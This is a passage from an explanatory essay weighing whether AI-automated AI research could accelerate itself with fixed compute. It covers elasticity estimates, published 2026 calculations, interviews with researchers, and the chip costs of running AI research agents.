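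Studies of other industries also tend to measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company became as good as its best. That exceeds the fivefold limit implied by an elasticity of 0.7 with compute fixed. Either the elasticity is above 0.7 or the guess is too high, and the survey is too small to show which.

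Another reply is that economists usually find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought argues that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. However, they would still have to learn which new ways of working produce better models, and this may itself require experiments.

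The note says that, in the theoretical limit, enough AI researchers could replace experiments completely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but it acknowledges that this is impractical. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP to write one token, so working out a single multiplication in words would take at least 200 billion times as much computation as doing it directly on the chip.

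Both sides also extrapolate far beyond the available data. Forethought notes that studies of other industries often cover only a twofold range in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The formula may not hold over such a wide range, which is equally a reason to doubt estimates of a high ceiling and estimates of a low one.

### Do better methods make experiments cheaper?

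Forethought's most important objection is that research needs experiments rather than raw compute. Better methods would let the same chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments on models of a given quality, increasing both inputs at once. In the production function, doubling both inputs always doubles research effort, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes λ > β whatever the elasticity.

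This argument fails if experiments have to keep up with the best models. A company that learns to train with half the compute will probably use the saving to build a better model rather than the same one with less compute. As Whitfill and Wu note, the improvement then increases effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same.

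Davidson replies that if frontier experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer experiments of that size were possible, yet methods kept improving. This is good evidence against the extreme view that only near-frontier experiments matter, but weaker evidence about a future with fixed chips, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to methods that help more at larger scales. The growth of training runs may have made methods look better even as useful new ideas became harder to find.

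The note also argues that AI can improve by several routes and that it would be enough for any one of them to avoid the compute limit. Developers might, for example, improve a model's scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and divide up its work. They might also have models generate better training data, but that takes a lot of GPU time. How much AI could improve through scaffolding alone is unknown.

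Davidson's view is closer to Epoch AI's than one would expect from the length of his list. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute, which counts efficiency gains as well as chips, could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He expects compute to matter little early in such an acceleration and possibly a great deal later.

### What the 2026 calculations add

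Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity. They ask how much each improvement in AI currently raises research effort, measured against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index, and the calculation assumes that better methods have the same effect. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

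They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost 12-fold gain.

The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, not to research as a whole. At an elasticity of 0.7, with equal weights and fixed compute, four times the labour would raise research effort only 1.8-fold, or less than 4% per point. But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which all kinds of methods together improve efficiency tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. They think the benefit of each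 point is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can speed up research. AI can become more capable, so that it does a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, so that it does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform. With a fixed number of chips, self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because capability gains alone spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks humans still do. At the paper's baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold.

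He calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and acceleration requires both to exceed 1. The efficiency of AI grew by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, while research staff grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The return for efficiency is therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, based mainly on how quickly AI agents' time horizons have grown.

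These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The result depended most on how fast efficiency is improving. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement, but it occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

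Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for experiments, so all 200,000 draws assume that a shortage of experiments will not stop progress. If that assumption is wrong, fewer draws would lead to acceleration. The 49% is therefore better evidence that AI could supply enough research labour than that this labour could make progress without more chips.

### What AI researchers expect

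AI researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of compute would limit automated research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Of the 16 who mentioned possible constraints on automated research, 11 named compute and five named data. Some saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

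Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the first harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. An AI researcher that can't judge its ideas needs more compute, because it has to test more of them.

The sample was neither large nor random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some through personal contacts. The interviews took place before the use of research agents grew rapidly in 2026. They show that compute is a common concern among specialists but do not measure how strong the limit is.

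### AI that saves compute

Some AI systems have already reduced the computing time that other models need. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%. On a training budget of $500 million, that would save $5 million. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of that size, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. A 1% saving is also equivalent to less than four days of growth in the world's stock of AI chips at recent rates.

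Anthropic has reported a much larger gain, a 52-fold speed-up on a test in which its model made training code run faster. Such a result depends heavily on how slow the code was at the start, and leading developers have already tuned their code. If pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, as Denain and Wu assume, running the same calculations faster could speed it up by at most three to seven times. Further gains would need methods that use fewer calculations.

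Small experiments leave much more room for improvement. ASI-Arch's exploration runs took 67 times as long as they would have at 40% utilisation, so a 52-fold speed-up is at least conceivable for runs like these.

However, speeding up one part of a process soon stops helping. If an experiment spends half its time on training and half on other work, making the training 52 times as fast makes the whole experiment only 1.96 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at until the other parts limit progress.

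Speed tests are also unusually easy for AI because the agent can measure its success within minutes. They don't test whether it can choose a research direction, notice that a result is misleading, or check whether a change still helps in a model a thousand times larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging. So far, the evidence that AI can save compute is strongest for well-defined engineering and much weaker for the experiments used to choose which design to build.

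### AI researchers need chips too

The production function treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but AI labour runs on the same chips as experiments. Estimates of how many chips AI researchers would need vary widely. If a day of research work takes 500,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, one H100 at 3% utilisation could do about 26 days' work each day. A million AI researchers would then need about 39,000 H100s, or roughly 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

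OpenAI's actual use of agents suggests a much higher figure. A typical researcher there uses about $600 of agent work a day at customer prices. That pays for about three eight-hour days of work by a single agent, at roughly $190 a day. If serving costs are as small a share of the price as they are at Anthropic, each eight-hour day costs OpenAI about $28. A million agents working eight hours every day would then cost about $10 billion a year, enough to rent 590,000 H100s, or a third of OpenAI's stock of chips. This figure is higher largely because real agents read far more than they write, and perhaps because they use larger models.

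Customers also compete for these chips. In 10 of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants gave limited compute as a reason companies might keep their best research models to themselves. One suggested that $100,000 of compute could replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries, which would make the model worth more inside the company than outside it.

As AI researchers become cheaper to run, the best division of chips depends again on the elasticity:

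chips for AI researchers ÷ chips for experiments ∝ (cost of running an AI researcher)^(1 − σ)

Suppose a company splits its research chips equally between AI researchers and experiments, and the computing power needed to run each AI researcher then falls by a factor of 1,000. If the elasticity is 0.7, the company should cut the AI researchers' share of the chips from 50% to about 11% and give the rest to experiments, because it would have more ideas than it could test. If the elasticity is 2.58, it should use nearly all its chips to run AI researchers.

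This suggests a way to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies use their chips. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents is weak evidence of substitution, because the agents had only just become useful enough to take on much of the work. Their share would have risen from almost nothing at any elasticity. A better test will come when agents already do most of the routine research and their running costs continue to fall.
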